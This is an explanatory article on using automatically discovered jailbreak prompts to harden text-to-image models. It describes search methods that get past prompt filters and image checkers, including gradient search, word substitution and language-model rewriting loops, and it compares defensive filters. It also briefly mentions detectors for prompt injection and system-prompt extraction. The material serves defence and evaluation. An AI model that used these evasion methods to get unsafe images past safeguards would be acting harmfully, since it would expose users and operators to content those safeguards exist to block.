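# Using automatically discovered prompts to harden text-to-image systems

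## What are automatically discovered prompts, and where can a defender use them?

A discovered prompt is a written description, found by an automated search, that makes a text-to-image system produce an unsafe image. Systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney turn prompts into pictures and can produce sexual, violent or hateful ones, so their operators add safeguards. Red teams test those safeguards by attacking the system to find its weaknesses. Testing by hand is slow and expensive, and since about 2023 researchers have built programs that do much of the work. One program proposes a prompt, another checks the resulting picture, and the search continues from whatever succeeded.

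Hardening a system means changing it so that attacks succeed less often. A list of discovered prompts records where the system failed, so defenders can use it to train the system's defences. But a system that learns to stop every prompt on the list may still fail against new prompts found by a different search method.

### One request through the system

When a user asks a typical online service for a harmless image, such as a painting of a harbour at dusk, the request first goes to a prompt filter, which may combine a list of banned terms with a classifier trained on harmful text. If the filter flags the request, the service doesn't generate an image. Otherwise, a text encoder converts the words into vectors. In Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most research in this field, the encoder is part of CLIP, a network trained to place matching texts and images close together in the same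 vector space.

The vectors then steer the denoiser, a network that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image emerges. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey of work up to June 2024, set out the arithmetic. At every step the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's vectors c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the system combines the two predictions:

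ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · [ε(c) − ε(∅)], with α greater than 1.

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and α amplifies it. A decoder turns the finished result into pixels, and an image checker then screens the picture. According to *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), Stable Diffusion's built-in checker compares the picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of unsafe topics and withholds the picture if the similarity passes a threshold.

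Discovered prompts can serve as training data at each of these points:

- **Prompt filter.** The defender adds discovered prompts to the filter's examples of harmful text. The image model stays as it was.
- **Text encoder.** The defender fine-tunes the encoder so that a discovered prompt no longer maps to vectors that steer towards the unsafe picture.
- **Denoiser.** The defender fine-tunes the denoiser so that it produces something harmless even when the vectors do point towards an unsafe concept. Concept erasure, which removes a chosen concept such as nudity from a model, often works here.
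- **Image checker.** The pictures that discovered prompts produce become new examples for the checker.

Zhang and colleagues call the filter and the checker external safeguards because they work independently of the model's parameters, and they call changes within the model internal safeguards. The distinction matters for open models because anyone who runs a copy of Stable Diffusion can switch the checker off, and Mehrabi and colleagues ran their main experiments without it. A change to the weights is copied along with the model, but it is more likely to cause damage because the model uses the same weights to generate other images, such as the harbour.

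Some internal safeguards require no training. Safe Stable Diffusion, for example, steers the denoising steps away from unsafe content as the image forms. Its strength settings range from "weak" to "max", and it appears in several of the experiments below.

### Three families of search method

Search methods differ in the access they need and in the space they search.

Gradient search needs access to the model's weights (white-box access). It calculates how small changes to the prompt's tokens (the word fragments that the encoder processes) or to its embedding would affect a target quantity, then adjusts the tokens or embedding in the favourable direction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three places where attackers define that quantity. A target in an image classifier's output is the hardest to optimise because the calculation has to run through image generation. A target in the denoiser's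 noise predictions is easier, and one in CLIP's embedding space is easiest. The resulting prompts are usually strings of unrelated words.

Black-box word substitution needs only the ability to submit prompts and observe the results. The program starts from a request that the filter would block and looks for replacements for the offending words. The standard example is SneakyPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the replacements. Its search space is comparatively small because only a few positions in the sentence change.

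Rewriting by a language model with feedback also works without access to the image model's internals, but it changes whole sentences. The language model drafts a prompt, receives some signal about the resulting image, and drafts another. The prompts are normally in fluent English. This family of methods has grown quickly as language models have improved and as developers have added models that can also interpret images. A recent method, from *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), needs no training of its own. One agent proposes prompts, another judges, and both use the text and the image together.

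The sorting is imperfect, because some black-box programs evolve entire prompts with a genetic algorithm and use neither gradients nor a language model. Even when a search needs access that a closed model doesn't give, an attacker can run it on an open model and then try the prompts on the closed one. In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack open versions of Stable Diffusion, then sent its prompts once each to three commercial services. Between 30% and 70% of the prompts in the nudity category got past the safeguards and produced a clearly unsafe image.

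The family determines what a defender's training data look like. Zhang and colleagues reviewed attacks that aim to produce harmful images and found that all but four methods produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar detector could catch. The other four all used a language model. A filter trained mainly on garbled text could therefore catch most attacks of that period by detecting the garbling, without getting any better at catching fluent rewrites.

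### A feedback loop in practice: FLIRT

FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) shows that a search of this kind needs few components. Mehrabi and colleagues gave a small language model, GPT-Neo, an instruction and a few hand-written example prompts. The model wrote a similar prompt, and the target system generated an image from it. Two classifiers then checked the image, Q16 for inappropriate content in general and NudeNet for nudity. If either flagged the image, the prompt counted as a success and became a candidate for the list of examples that the language model would imitate next. The loop ran for 1,000 rounds from each of three starting sets of examples.

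The researchers tried several rules for updating the list. The most effective rule scored each prompt by adding the two classifiers' probabilities that its image was unsafe, and replaced the lowest-scoring example only if a new prompt scored higher. The updates changed only the list of examples and left the language model's weights fixed.

FLIRT's headline success rates were about 80% against plain Stable Diffusion and about 60% against the Safe Stable Diffusion variants. An earlier method that also learned from examples, but without continuing feedback, reached about 30% and 20%. These figures are from 2023 and were measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a language model that is tiny by present standards. They also somewhat overstate the method's success, since its most effective variant often repeated prompts.

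### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield an unsafe image. Some papers call it the failure rate, from the defender's point of view. Discovery papers differ in what they count as an attempt and in who or what decides that an image is unsafe.

In *ART*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that look harmless, because ordinary users might type them by accident. They generated five images per prompt and counted a success if the prompt passed a set of text detectors and at least one image set off any of their image detectors. By that measure, their method succeeded 57.87% of the time against Stable Diffusion 2.1. Wang and colleagues tested the same method on the same model, but they generated one image per prompt, filtered both text and images, and required a minimum harmfulness score for the image. The success rate was then between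 0% and 4.6%, depending on the category. This stricter test is closer to what an outsider could achieve against a guarded service. The *ART* result is closer to what happens when many people use an unguarded model many times.

Whether a test counts prompts that text detectors would flag can matter just as much. Xu, Chen and colleagues ran FLIRT as a baseline in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, and it had a success rate of 70%. When they counted only prompts that also passed their text detectors, the rate for the same run fell to about 32%. Their own method, FGPI, succeeded against Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 47% of its starting prompts after one round of rewriting, 77% after three, 89% after five and 99% after ten. A low success rate after hardening may therefore mean only that the tester ran too few rounds.

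Classifiers add their own errors. Li and colleagues ran ordinary photo captions through their test as a control, and about 6% counted as successful attacks. They attribute this mainly to over-sensitive detectors. A hardened system could not score much below 6% on their test, however safe it was. They also point out that North Americans supplied most of the training labels for Q16, while three authors from Asia labelled the data for two of the other detectors, and that the two groups sometimes disagreed about what is harmful.

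Some evaluations use a fixed list of prompts instead of searching for them. One widely used list is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with their work on Safe Latent Diffusion, the technique behind Safe Stable Diffusion. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Its prompts come from keyword searches on Lexica, a public gallery where people share prompts and the resulting images. Li and colleagues built their own dataset the same way, using 81 keywords, about three times as many as I2P. People wrote the I2P prompts for their own purposes, and no program tuned them against a model, so a good result on I2P is evidence that a model handles risky everyday requests well, but only weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who searches for prompts.

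Hardening also has drawbacks that attack success rate doesn't measure. For a prompt filter, the main one is the share of harmless requests it blocks. For an image model, researchers usually report FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower means better image quality. A model that answered every prompt with a grey square would never produce a harmful image, but its FID would be very high.

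### Replaying old prompts and attacking afresh

A defender can most easily test a hardened system by replaying the old prompts and counting how many still work. This tests the system against an attacker who has learned nothing since the hardening. An adaptive attack runs the search again on the hardened system to look for any remaining weaknesses.

FLIRT reports results for both replayed prompts and a fresh search, although it tested Safe Stable Diffusion variants rather than systems hardened on discovered prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues took prompts that had worked on plain Stable Diffusion and replayed them on the "strong" variant, where 72.1% still produced unsafe images. In a fresh search against that variant, 84.6% of prompts succeeded. On the "max" variant, the replay had the higher success rate, at 54.7% compared with 41.0% for the fresh search. Subtracting one rate from the other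 would be misleading because the replay included only prompts that had already succeeded once, whereas the fresh search counted every prompt the language model wrote, including early failures.

A separate matter is which search method supplies the test. A held-out attack uses a search method whose prompts played no part in the hardening. Suppose a defender trains a system on prompts from method A and then tests it with method B. The reduction in B's success is the carry-over:

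carry-over = (B's success rate before hardening) − (B's success rate after hardening).

If A falls from 80% to 10% while B falls from 70% to 60%, the hardening worked very well against A but lowered B's success rate by only ten percentage points. The comparison is valid only if the tester counts successes the same way and allows the same number of attempts both times. B's prompts can be old ones collected on the original system or new ones found by searching on the hardened system. The most demanding test runs a new search against the hardened system, using a search method that the defender did not train on.

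### The full loop, and where discovery papers stop

Hardening with discovered prompts is a cycle. The defender runs one or more search methods against the current system. Classifiers or people then check that the resulting images are unsafe and label how. The defender trains the filter, the encoder, the denoiser or the checker on these labelled examples, along with harmless ones so that the system remains useful. The defender then attacks the changed system again, and any new successful prompts can be used to start another round.

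A company that runs this cycle on its own product has an advantage over outsiders. Wang and colleagues' training method requires measuring how harmful each image is, even when the filter has blocked it. They note that this is feasible with open models and for service providers, but difficult for anyone who can only use the service from outside.

Papers that introduce search methods often give hardening as a reason for the work. Mehrabi and colleagues write that FLIRT can "evaluate and enhance models", but in their experiments they only find prompts, vary the search and try the prompts on other models. They do not train a defence on the prompts.

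The later papers follow the same pattern. Li and colleagues call their datasets "crucial tools to enhance the robustness of text-to-image models", but do not use them to harden any model. Xu and colleagues say their method offers insight into robustness, and their main experiments measure success, diversity and transfer between models. Like Li and colleagues, they deliberately left out concept erasure and external safety detectors, so most of their results concern models without added defences. Wang and colleagues come closest to hardening a system. They attack models with a filter in place and call the discovery of such prompts "critical for improving the robustness" of services. They also suggest fine-tuning prompt filters on the prompts they found, but they leave the filter in their own experiments unchanged.

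This gap in the evidence is not a sign that hardening fails, since a paper can be good at finding prompts without trying to repair a model. But a high success rate in a discovery paper does not show that its prompts are good training data for a defence. These papers do show that such material can train a better attacker. Wang and colleagues collected roughly 2,000 high-scoring prompts in each of three categories from preliminary attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used them to fine-tune their attacking language model. Xu and colleagues built more than 6,000 training conversations for their attacking model, partly from the dataset that Li and colleagues had released to help make models safer.

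## How does a list of successful attacks become training data?

An automated search leaves a log of prompts, the images they produced and the classifiers' scores. The log contains repeated entries, some wrong labels and few requests that the system should accept. A defender has to fix these problems before training on the log.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 12,251 risky prompts for a benchmark and kept only 6,432 after such cleaning. First they had the language model GPT-4o rewrite every prompt in clear English. They then deleted near-duplicates, assigned harm categories with GPT-4o and checked the categories by hand. Next they generated pictures with two image models and discarded prompts whose pictures did not show the intended harm. Finally, they noted which visual elements made each remaining picture risky.

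A defender working with discovered prompts needs most of these steps but should skip the rewriting. Rewriting the prompts into polished English would remove the garbled wording that gradient search often produces, so the filter would not be trained on the text an attacker sends. The defender should also check the pictures the prompts produce on the system that needs hardening, because a prompt that fails on two other models may still work there.

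### Counting distinct successes

A high success rate doesn't guarantee much training data, because an attack method can generate the same prompts repeatedly. When Mehrabi and colleagues ran FLIRT for 1,000 rounds against the "medium" variant of Safe Stable Diffusion, the scoring rule succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only 30.8% of its prompts were unique. The last-in-first-out (LIFO) rule, which replaces only the newest example, succeeded 49.8% of the time, and 96.8% of its prompts were unique.

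Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate of the distinct successes:

- Scoring: 1,000 × 0.908 × 0.308 ≈ 280
- LIFO: 1,000 × 0.498 × 0.968 ≈ 482

The estimate assumes that success and uniqueness are independent. This is doubtful for the scoring rule, where the language model tends to repeat prompts because they work, so the true number is probably below 280. The ranking of the two rules still holds without the assumption. If 30.8% unique means 308 different prompts, the scoring rule can't have produced more than 308 distinct successes. LIFO produced 968 different prompts and failed in 502 rounds, so even if every failure came from a different prompt, at least 466 different prompts succeeded.

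First-in-first-out (FIFO) replaces the oldest example in the list. Scoring-LIFO replaces the newest example if the new prompt improves the score, and forces a replacement if the list hasn't changed for several rounds.

| Method | Success rate | Unique prompts | Estimated distinct successes | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 90.8% | 30.8% | 280 | 216–308 |
| FIFO | 54.7% | 66.8% | 365 | 215–547 |
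| Scoring-LIFO | 56.3% | 95.1% | 535 | 514–563 |
| LIFO | 49.8% | 96.8% | 482 | 466–498 |
| Earlier method without continuing feedback | 23.9% | 98.7% | 236 | 226–239 |

These are averages over three sets of starting examples. LIFO's success rate varied more between sets than scoring's, with a standard deviation of 22.4 percentage points compared with 7.6. A LIFO run one standard deviation below average would yield only about 265 distinct successes, so a defender should not rely on a single run.

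Repetition can be much worse than this. When Mehrabi and colleagues used another language model, BLOOM, against the "weak" variant, the scoring rule succeeded 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique, or about 39 in a thousand rounds. Adding a reward for diversity to the score reduces the repetition but also lowers the success rate somewhat.

Prompts in the list may differ by only a word or two. To find these near-copies, a program converts each prompt into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of each pair, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP vectors for their benchmark and deleted a prompt if its similarity to any other exceeded 0.8. Comparing every pair is slow for large collections, so *T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark with 70,000 prompts, used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors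 into the same bucket so that the program compares only prompts within a bucket.

CLIP vectors could be a poor way to find duplicates among prompts from gradient searches that aim at a target in CLIP's own vector space. Two such prompts may have nearly the same vector but no words in common. The 0.8 rule would delete one of them, even though both are useful examples for a filter that checks a prompt's wording. A defender can avoid this by also comparing the wording before deleting anything.

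### Errors in the image labels

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how classifier errors affect their search by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels for pictures from plain Stable Diffusion. With one set of starting examples, the scoring rule's success rate fell from 93.2% with no labels flipped to 89.0% with 5% flipped, 87.9% with 10% and 77.6% with 20%.

The search tolerates noise because a wrong verdict has a limited effect. It may put a useless prompt among the examples that the language model imitates, but a later round can replace that prompt. A wrong label in a training set stays there, and the defence learns from it on every pass through the data, so the result doesn't show whether training would tolerate noise equally well.

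The less often an attack really works, the larger the share of errors in the list of successes. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of both safe and unsafe pictures wrong. If 900 of 1,000 pictures are unsafe, it correctly flags 855 of them and wrongly flags 5 safe ones, so less than 1% of the list is wrong. If only 100 are unsafe, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 45 safe ones, so about a third of the list is wrong. The share of errors therefore rises as the defence improves, and a defender who repeats the cycle needs more human checking in later rounds.

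Real errors are also less random than coin flips, because a search rewarded for setting off a classifier will collect pictures that fool that classifier along with pictures that are really unsafe. A second classifier not used in the search can catch some of the mistakes, but classifiers differ greatly. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* reports FLIRT's success rate against a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 under three judges. The rate was 33.26% with the general-purpose model Gemma 3 as the judge, 24.14% with LLaVA Guard, a model specialised in image safety, and 0.08% with Google's SafeSearch service. Depending on the judge, about a third of the attack's prompts would become training data, or almost none.

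The choice of image checker also affects which attack looks most productive. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had language models write prompts from descriptions of attack strategies, without human-written examples. NudeNet flagged 51% of the resulting pictures, the highest share in their comparison, while Stable Diffusion's own checker flagged 1.5%, the lowest.

Labels that record the degree of harm preserve some of this uncertainty. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a large dataset for training safety classifiers, uses ordered safety labels, while most datasets use only "safe" and "unsafe". A defender can then train on the clear cases and send those in the middle of the scale to human reviewers.

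### Innocent text, unsafe picture

The hardest entries to label pair a harmless-looking prompt with a harmful-looking picture. *ART* used three text detectors and three image detectors to select prompts for its dataset, following much the same rule it used to count successes. Every prompt in the dataset therefore counts as safe text, but this means only that three existing detectors found no problem. A picture counts as unsafe if any image detector flags it, so false alarms accumulate. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of safe pictures would together flag about 14%, if their errors were independent.

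If the defender labels such prompts harmful because the pictures were, the prompt filter will learn to associate ordinary words with harm. Prompts written by people show how this could happen. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which participants looked for safe-looking prompts that made image models produce unsafe pictures. The words most strongly associated with sexual images included "art", "digital", "light" and "illustration". A filter that learned this association might block a request for a digital illustration of a harbour in evening light.

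The competition's first round produced 1,518 prompt–picture pairs from 88 participants, with about 1,240 unique prompts. Five professional raters judged the text and the picture of each pair separately. A machine classifier did the same, and the comparison for text is useful for deciding what a filter should learn:

| Verdict on the text | Pairs | Pictures that people rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
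| People and classifier: unsafe | 227 | 73.1% |
| People: unsafe; classifier: safe | 504 | 86.7% |
| People: safe; classifier: unsafe | 132 | 37.1% |
| People and classifier: safe | 657 | 64.1% |

The 504 prompts that only people recognised as unsafe are the most valuable new examples for a text filter, because their wording contains some evidence of the intended picture, such as a coded phrase, that the filter can learn to recognise. People and the filter both classified another 657 prompts as safe, but about 420 of these still produced unsafe pictures. If nothing in the text indicates harm, the fault is in the image model. The defender should therefore label these prompts as harmless when training the text filter, and use the prompt-picture pairs to train the text encoder, the denoiser or the image checker. The division between the two groups is imperfect, because the raters answered questions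 about the picture as well as the prompt, and an unpleasant picture may have made its prompt look more suspicious.

This approach requires separate labels for text and picture. A single "benign" label can hide attacks. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) sorts the prompts of eight public datasets into harm categories. Its "benign" category includes both innocent prompts and attacks too obscure for a person to recognise easily. This is reasonable for describing the datasets, but a filter trained on the label would learn to let disguised attacks through.

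Recording how often a prompt produces an unsafe picture also helps, because the result varies with the random starting noise. If only one picture in five is unsafe, a filter that blocks the prompt also blocks four acceptable pictures for every unsafe one, so it is better to let the image checker catch the unsafe ones.

Adversarial Nibbler complements automated searches because people find failures that depend on cultural knowledge and can explain what they did. Each participant named the kind of attack and rewrote the prompt to describe the harm in the picture explicitly. This gives a filter two texts to learn from, one disguised and one plain, with the same harmful meaning.

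Human data have their own biases, however. One participant supplied about 37% of the pairs, so the organisers used only a sample of that person's contributions to keep them from dominating the analysis. Participants and raters also disagreed about some harms. Participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters agreed on only 3 of them. Participants marked 821 pictures as sexual, and a majority of raters agreed on 769. A defender who keeps only majority-approved labels will therefore have plenty of data on sexual images but almost none on stereotypes.

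### Balancing the categories

The data are often uneven even before such disputes. Four rounds of Adversarial Nibbler produced 6,105 prompts, or 3,748 without duplicates, and sexual content was eight times as common as hate. A defence trained on this unbalanced set could score well on average by learning mostly about nudity. For *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye and colleagues took 250 prompts from each of four categories, drawing on as many participants as possible.

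However, balancing categories by deleting prompts soon leaves too few. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 200 prompts for training from each of the seven categories of I2P, the list of risky everyday prompts. The test set was meant to have 100 more per category, but only 47 remained for hate. With so few prompts, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A better option for defenders with an automated search is to run it longer on the scarce categories.

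The training data also need balancing across search methods. The eight datasets that Bavalatti and colleagues reviewed contain 119,561 prompts, but two of them account for 85%. The dataset from P4D, a gradient search, has 4,467 prompts, while the one from SneakyPrompt, the word-substitution method, has 200. A defender who pooled these two without weighting would mostly train against P4D. The datasets also name their categories differently. For example, "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "sexual content" often mean much the same thing, so Bavalatti and colleagues had to relabel everything under one scheme.

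### Adding harmless counterparts

A filter also needs examples of acceptable requests that resemble the attacks in form. The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a classifier to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Adding 24 disguised attacks to the training data raised detection of attacks in unfamiliar encodings from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier labelled correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data had no harmless encoded prompts, so the classifier treated encoding itself as a sign of attack.

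A prompt filter can learn a similar shortcut from image datasets. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* matches its 1,400 I2P prompts with 1,400 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. I2P's gallery prompts often include lists of artists and style tags, while COCO captions are plain descriptions of scenes. The paper uses the data to train an image model, but a prompt filter trained on the same mixture could separate the two halves by style alone and appear very accurate.

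Xu and colleagues' procedure produces closer matches. To build the training conversations for their attacking model, they also ran FGPI's rewriting in reverse. A language model examined a prompt that worked, identified the strategy behind it and rewrote it to be harmless. An image model then generated a new picture, and detectors checked both the text and the picture. The original and rewritten prompts cover a similar subject, but only the original leads to an unsafe picture.

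A defender could use the pairs as contrasting examples for a filter or as a guide to what the image model should draw instead. In 5,671 conversations, the unsuccessful prompt and its picture both passed the detectors, but another 727 don't suit this purpose because both were unsafe. A filter might also learn the rewriting model's style, since that model wrote many of the harmless prompts. Using several rewriting models, or mixing in harmless prompts from real users, would make this less likely.

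For training the image model itself, pairs of pictures can be more useful than pairs of prompts. *PromptGuard* (2025), a defence for image generators, starts with 789 malicious prompts from three sources and creates a safer version of each unsafe picture by changing only the unsafe parts. Its developers inspected the pairs made from these prompts by hand. They also generated about 500 candidate prompts on everyday subjects such as food, animals and landscapes, so that the model would still handle ordinary requests.

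### Keeping whole search methods for the test

Before training, the defender must set some data aside for testing, usually by choosing 10% of the entries at random. But discovered prompts come in families. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye et al.) derived up to 28 new prompts from each human-written one. If a defender split such data at random, a test prompt from a family of 28 would have about 24 close relatives in the training set. The test would then mostly measure whether the defence recognises prompts similar to those it was trained on.

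Akhi measured the effect for prompt injection. With a random split, the classifier was 100% accurate, and 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When the test set included three types of attack that were absent from training, accuracy was 75.5%. Training on a quarter of the data gave almost the same accuracy, 76.2%, so more examples of the same attacks didn't help. This suggests that a defender choosing between FLIRT's update rules could gain more from a few dozen prompts found by a second search method than from another 200 found by the first.

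Keeping families together solves only part of the problem, because every prompt from one search method may share features that have nothing to do with harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found such features in 18 datasets of harmful and harmless text prompts. A classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. In ordinary tests, Fomin's detector ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in 99.6% of comparisons. The figure fell to 91.2% when he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

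The equivalent for image systems is to leave out a whole search method, train on the others and repeat this for each method in turn. The method left out must differ substantially from the rest. FLIRT's scoring and LIFO rules share a language model, starting examples and classifiers, so training on one and testing on the other would show little about how well the defence works against a gradient search. The defender must also not use the held-out prompts to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because even slight contamination can spoil the test, as Akhi's 24 extra examples show.

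*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* follows a strict version of this plan, in which both the starting prompts and the search methods used in the test are new to the system. It trains the system on I2P prompts and captions, without any output from a search method. It then tests the system by applying four search methods to I2P prompts held out from training: P4D, MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell.

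Holding out a method doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. Its developers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families pursue the same goal, so training on some may make the others easier to recognise. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same pool, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle harmless requests from elsewhere.

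Finally, datasets with different names may share prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes prompts from several earlier benchmarks, and FGPI's training conversations draw on Adversarial Nibbler and *ART*'s dataset. A defender who trained on FGPI's conversations and tested on Adversarial Nibbler would be testing partly on the training data. Recording every entry's original source, starting prompt and search method makes such overlaps easy to find before the data is split into training and test sets.

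## Can a prompt filter trained on known attacks stop new ones?

A filter trained on known attacks can often stop new ones if it works from the text encoder's vectors and the attacker hasn't adapted to it. In published tests, some filters catch more than 95% of the prompts from search methods not used in their training. An attacker who runs a new search against the filter itself still gets some prompts through. Filters also block harmless requests, which can easily outnumber the attacks they catch.

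What retraining involves depends on the kind of filter.

### From word lists to vectors

The simplest filter is a list of banned words, which can be updated by adding more. As a baseline, *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested a list of 578 harmful concepts on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would score 50%. The list classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained the listed words, but only 54.9% when a language model had replaced those words with synonyms.

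A defender can retrain a text classifier by adding discovered prompts to its labelled examples. Classifiers can recognise wording that isn't on a blocklist, but most available ones come from general content moderation and differ widely in strictness. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several on more than 35,000 prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30% of the unsafe prompts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The open-source NSFW-text-classifier flagged 73% of the unsafe prompts, but also 35% of the harmless ones.

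Both kinds of filter check the words, but the denoiser works from the vectors that the text encoder makes out of them. Gradient search can exploit this difference by finding a string that looks meaningless but has nearly the same vectors as an explicit request. Some newer filters therefore check the encoder's output or its internal calculations. Each of these filters is trained for one encoder, so a defender who switches to an image model with a different encoder usually has to retrain the filter.

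### Latent Guard: comparing prompts with a list of concepts

Latent Guard keeps the idea of a list but compares vectors instead of words. Its training data contained no attack prompts. Liu and colleagues produced the data in two steps:

1. For each of the 578 concepts, a language model wrote prompts that contained it. For "murder", one example is "a man gets murdered".
2. The language model then removed the harmful concept and left the rest of the sentence alone, which gave "a man gets kissed".

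This produced about 32,500 unsafe training prompts and as many safe counterparts. The researchers kept the text encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. The network takes a concept and a prompt, gives more weight to the prompt's words that relate to the concept, and produces one vector for the concept and one for the prompt.

The training is contrastive. It moves the vector for "murder" towards that of "a man gets murdered" and away from those of "a man gets kissed", the other safe prompts in the batch, and unsafe prompts about other concepts. Since "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" differ in only one word, the network can't separate them by subject or style.

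When a user submits a prompt, Latent Guard compares it with every concept on the list and blocks it if any is close enough. An operator can add a concept without retraining the filter. Liu and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts that were not in the training data. Accuracy was 86.7% when the prompts named the new concepts and 82.4% when they used synonyms, almost the same as for the original concepts. But the operator has to think of a concept before adding it. On a separate collection of unsafe and safe prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 54.8% with a random tenth of it.

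For the attack test, the researchers replaced each harmful concept in the unsafe prompts with a string found by a search on the text encoder. Accuracy fell from 86.8% with the original concepts to 82.9% with the replacements. The safe half of the test didn't change, so the whole loss came from the unsafe half, where detection fell by about eight percentage points.

A general-purpose language model that judged the text did better on these attacks, scoring 86.7%, but it scored only 74.7% on the plainly worded prompts. The safe half of the test set was again the same, so the model must have flagged the garbled prompts about 24 percentage points more often than the plainly worded ones. It was probably reacting to the garbling, which fluent attacks lack.

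### GuardT2I: turning the vectors back into text

In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reverse the text encoder. They ran 10 million captions from a large web collection through the encoder and trained the model to reconstruct each caption from the resulting vectors. They used no attack prompts, but they left sexual and other unsafe captions in the collection so that the model would learn to write about those subjects too.

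At run time the model writes out what the vectors mean, and the filter checks this reconstruction in two ways. It looks for any of 25 banned words and measures how similar the reconstruction is to what the user typed. A caption about bread and pastries comes back almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.99. A garbled attack prompt comes back as a crude but readable description of a sexual scene, with a similarity below 0.1 in most of the published examples.

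Most of the filter's ability to detect attacks comes from the similarity check. Yang and colleagues measured how often each check ranked an attack prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On prompts from SneakyPrompt, the word-substitution method, the banned-word check alone scored 53.3% and the similarity check alone scored 97.4%.

To compare attacks, Yang and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that it caught 95% of the prompts from each source, then counted how many harmless prompts it blocked at that setting. The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this measure as especially important for commercial services. The results varied enormously:

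| Source of the unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts blocked at 95% detection |
|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.35% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 6.6% |
| I2P, sexual prompts only | 25.5% |
| I2P, all categories | 35.0% |
| P4D | 41.7% |

The I2P prompts are readable requests from ordinary users, and the filter may reconstruct them almost as written, which would leave the similarity check with little to detect. P4D runs a gradient search on the denoiser's noise predictions, while MMA-Diffusion tries to match an explicit prompt's vectors in the text encoder. The filter reconstructs text from the encoder's vectors, so it may be better suited to MMA-Diffusion's prompts.

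The high figure for P4D comes mainly from the few attacks that were hardest to detect. With a threshold that blocked 5% of harmless prompts, only 8.75% of P4D attacks succeeded. Raising detection to 95% meant blocking about eight times as many harmless prompts.

### AEIOU: measuring a direction in each attention head

A text encoder processes a prompt in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small components that each gather different information from the words. The encoder then mixes their outputs into a final vector. Wang and colleagues found that some heads separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly and others don't, and that a head may separate violent prompts well but sexual ones badly. They argue that the mixing loses much of this separation, so AEIOU takes its measurements from the heads.

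For each head, the method collects the outputs for a set of safe prompts and a set of unsafe ones. It then uses linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the direction that best separates the two sets:

u = S⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

Here μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the average outputs for the two sets, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each set. The subtraction gives the direction from the safe average to the unsafe one. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which prompts of the same kind differ a lot.

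For each head, AEIOU scores a new prompt by the length of its output along u. It averages the scores over all heads and blocks the prompt if the average passes a threshold. Retraining means recomputing the averages and the spread with new prompts included, which is quick and needs little data. With only 10 training prompts, AEIOU caught 91.7% of unsafe prompts and blocked 2.8% of harmless ones. With 500, it caught 98.2% and blocked 0.9%.

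The standard version's training data included attack prompts, because Wang and colleagues drew its 2,000 training prompts at random from their whole collection, which contained prompts from five attack methods. They also trained a second version on only harmless prompts and ordinary unsafe prompts.

### Detection of each search method

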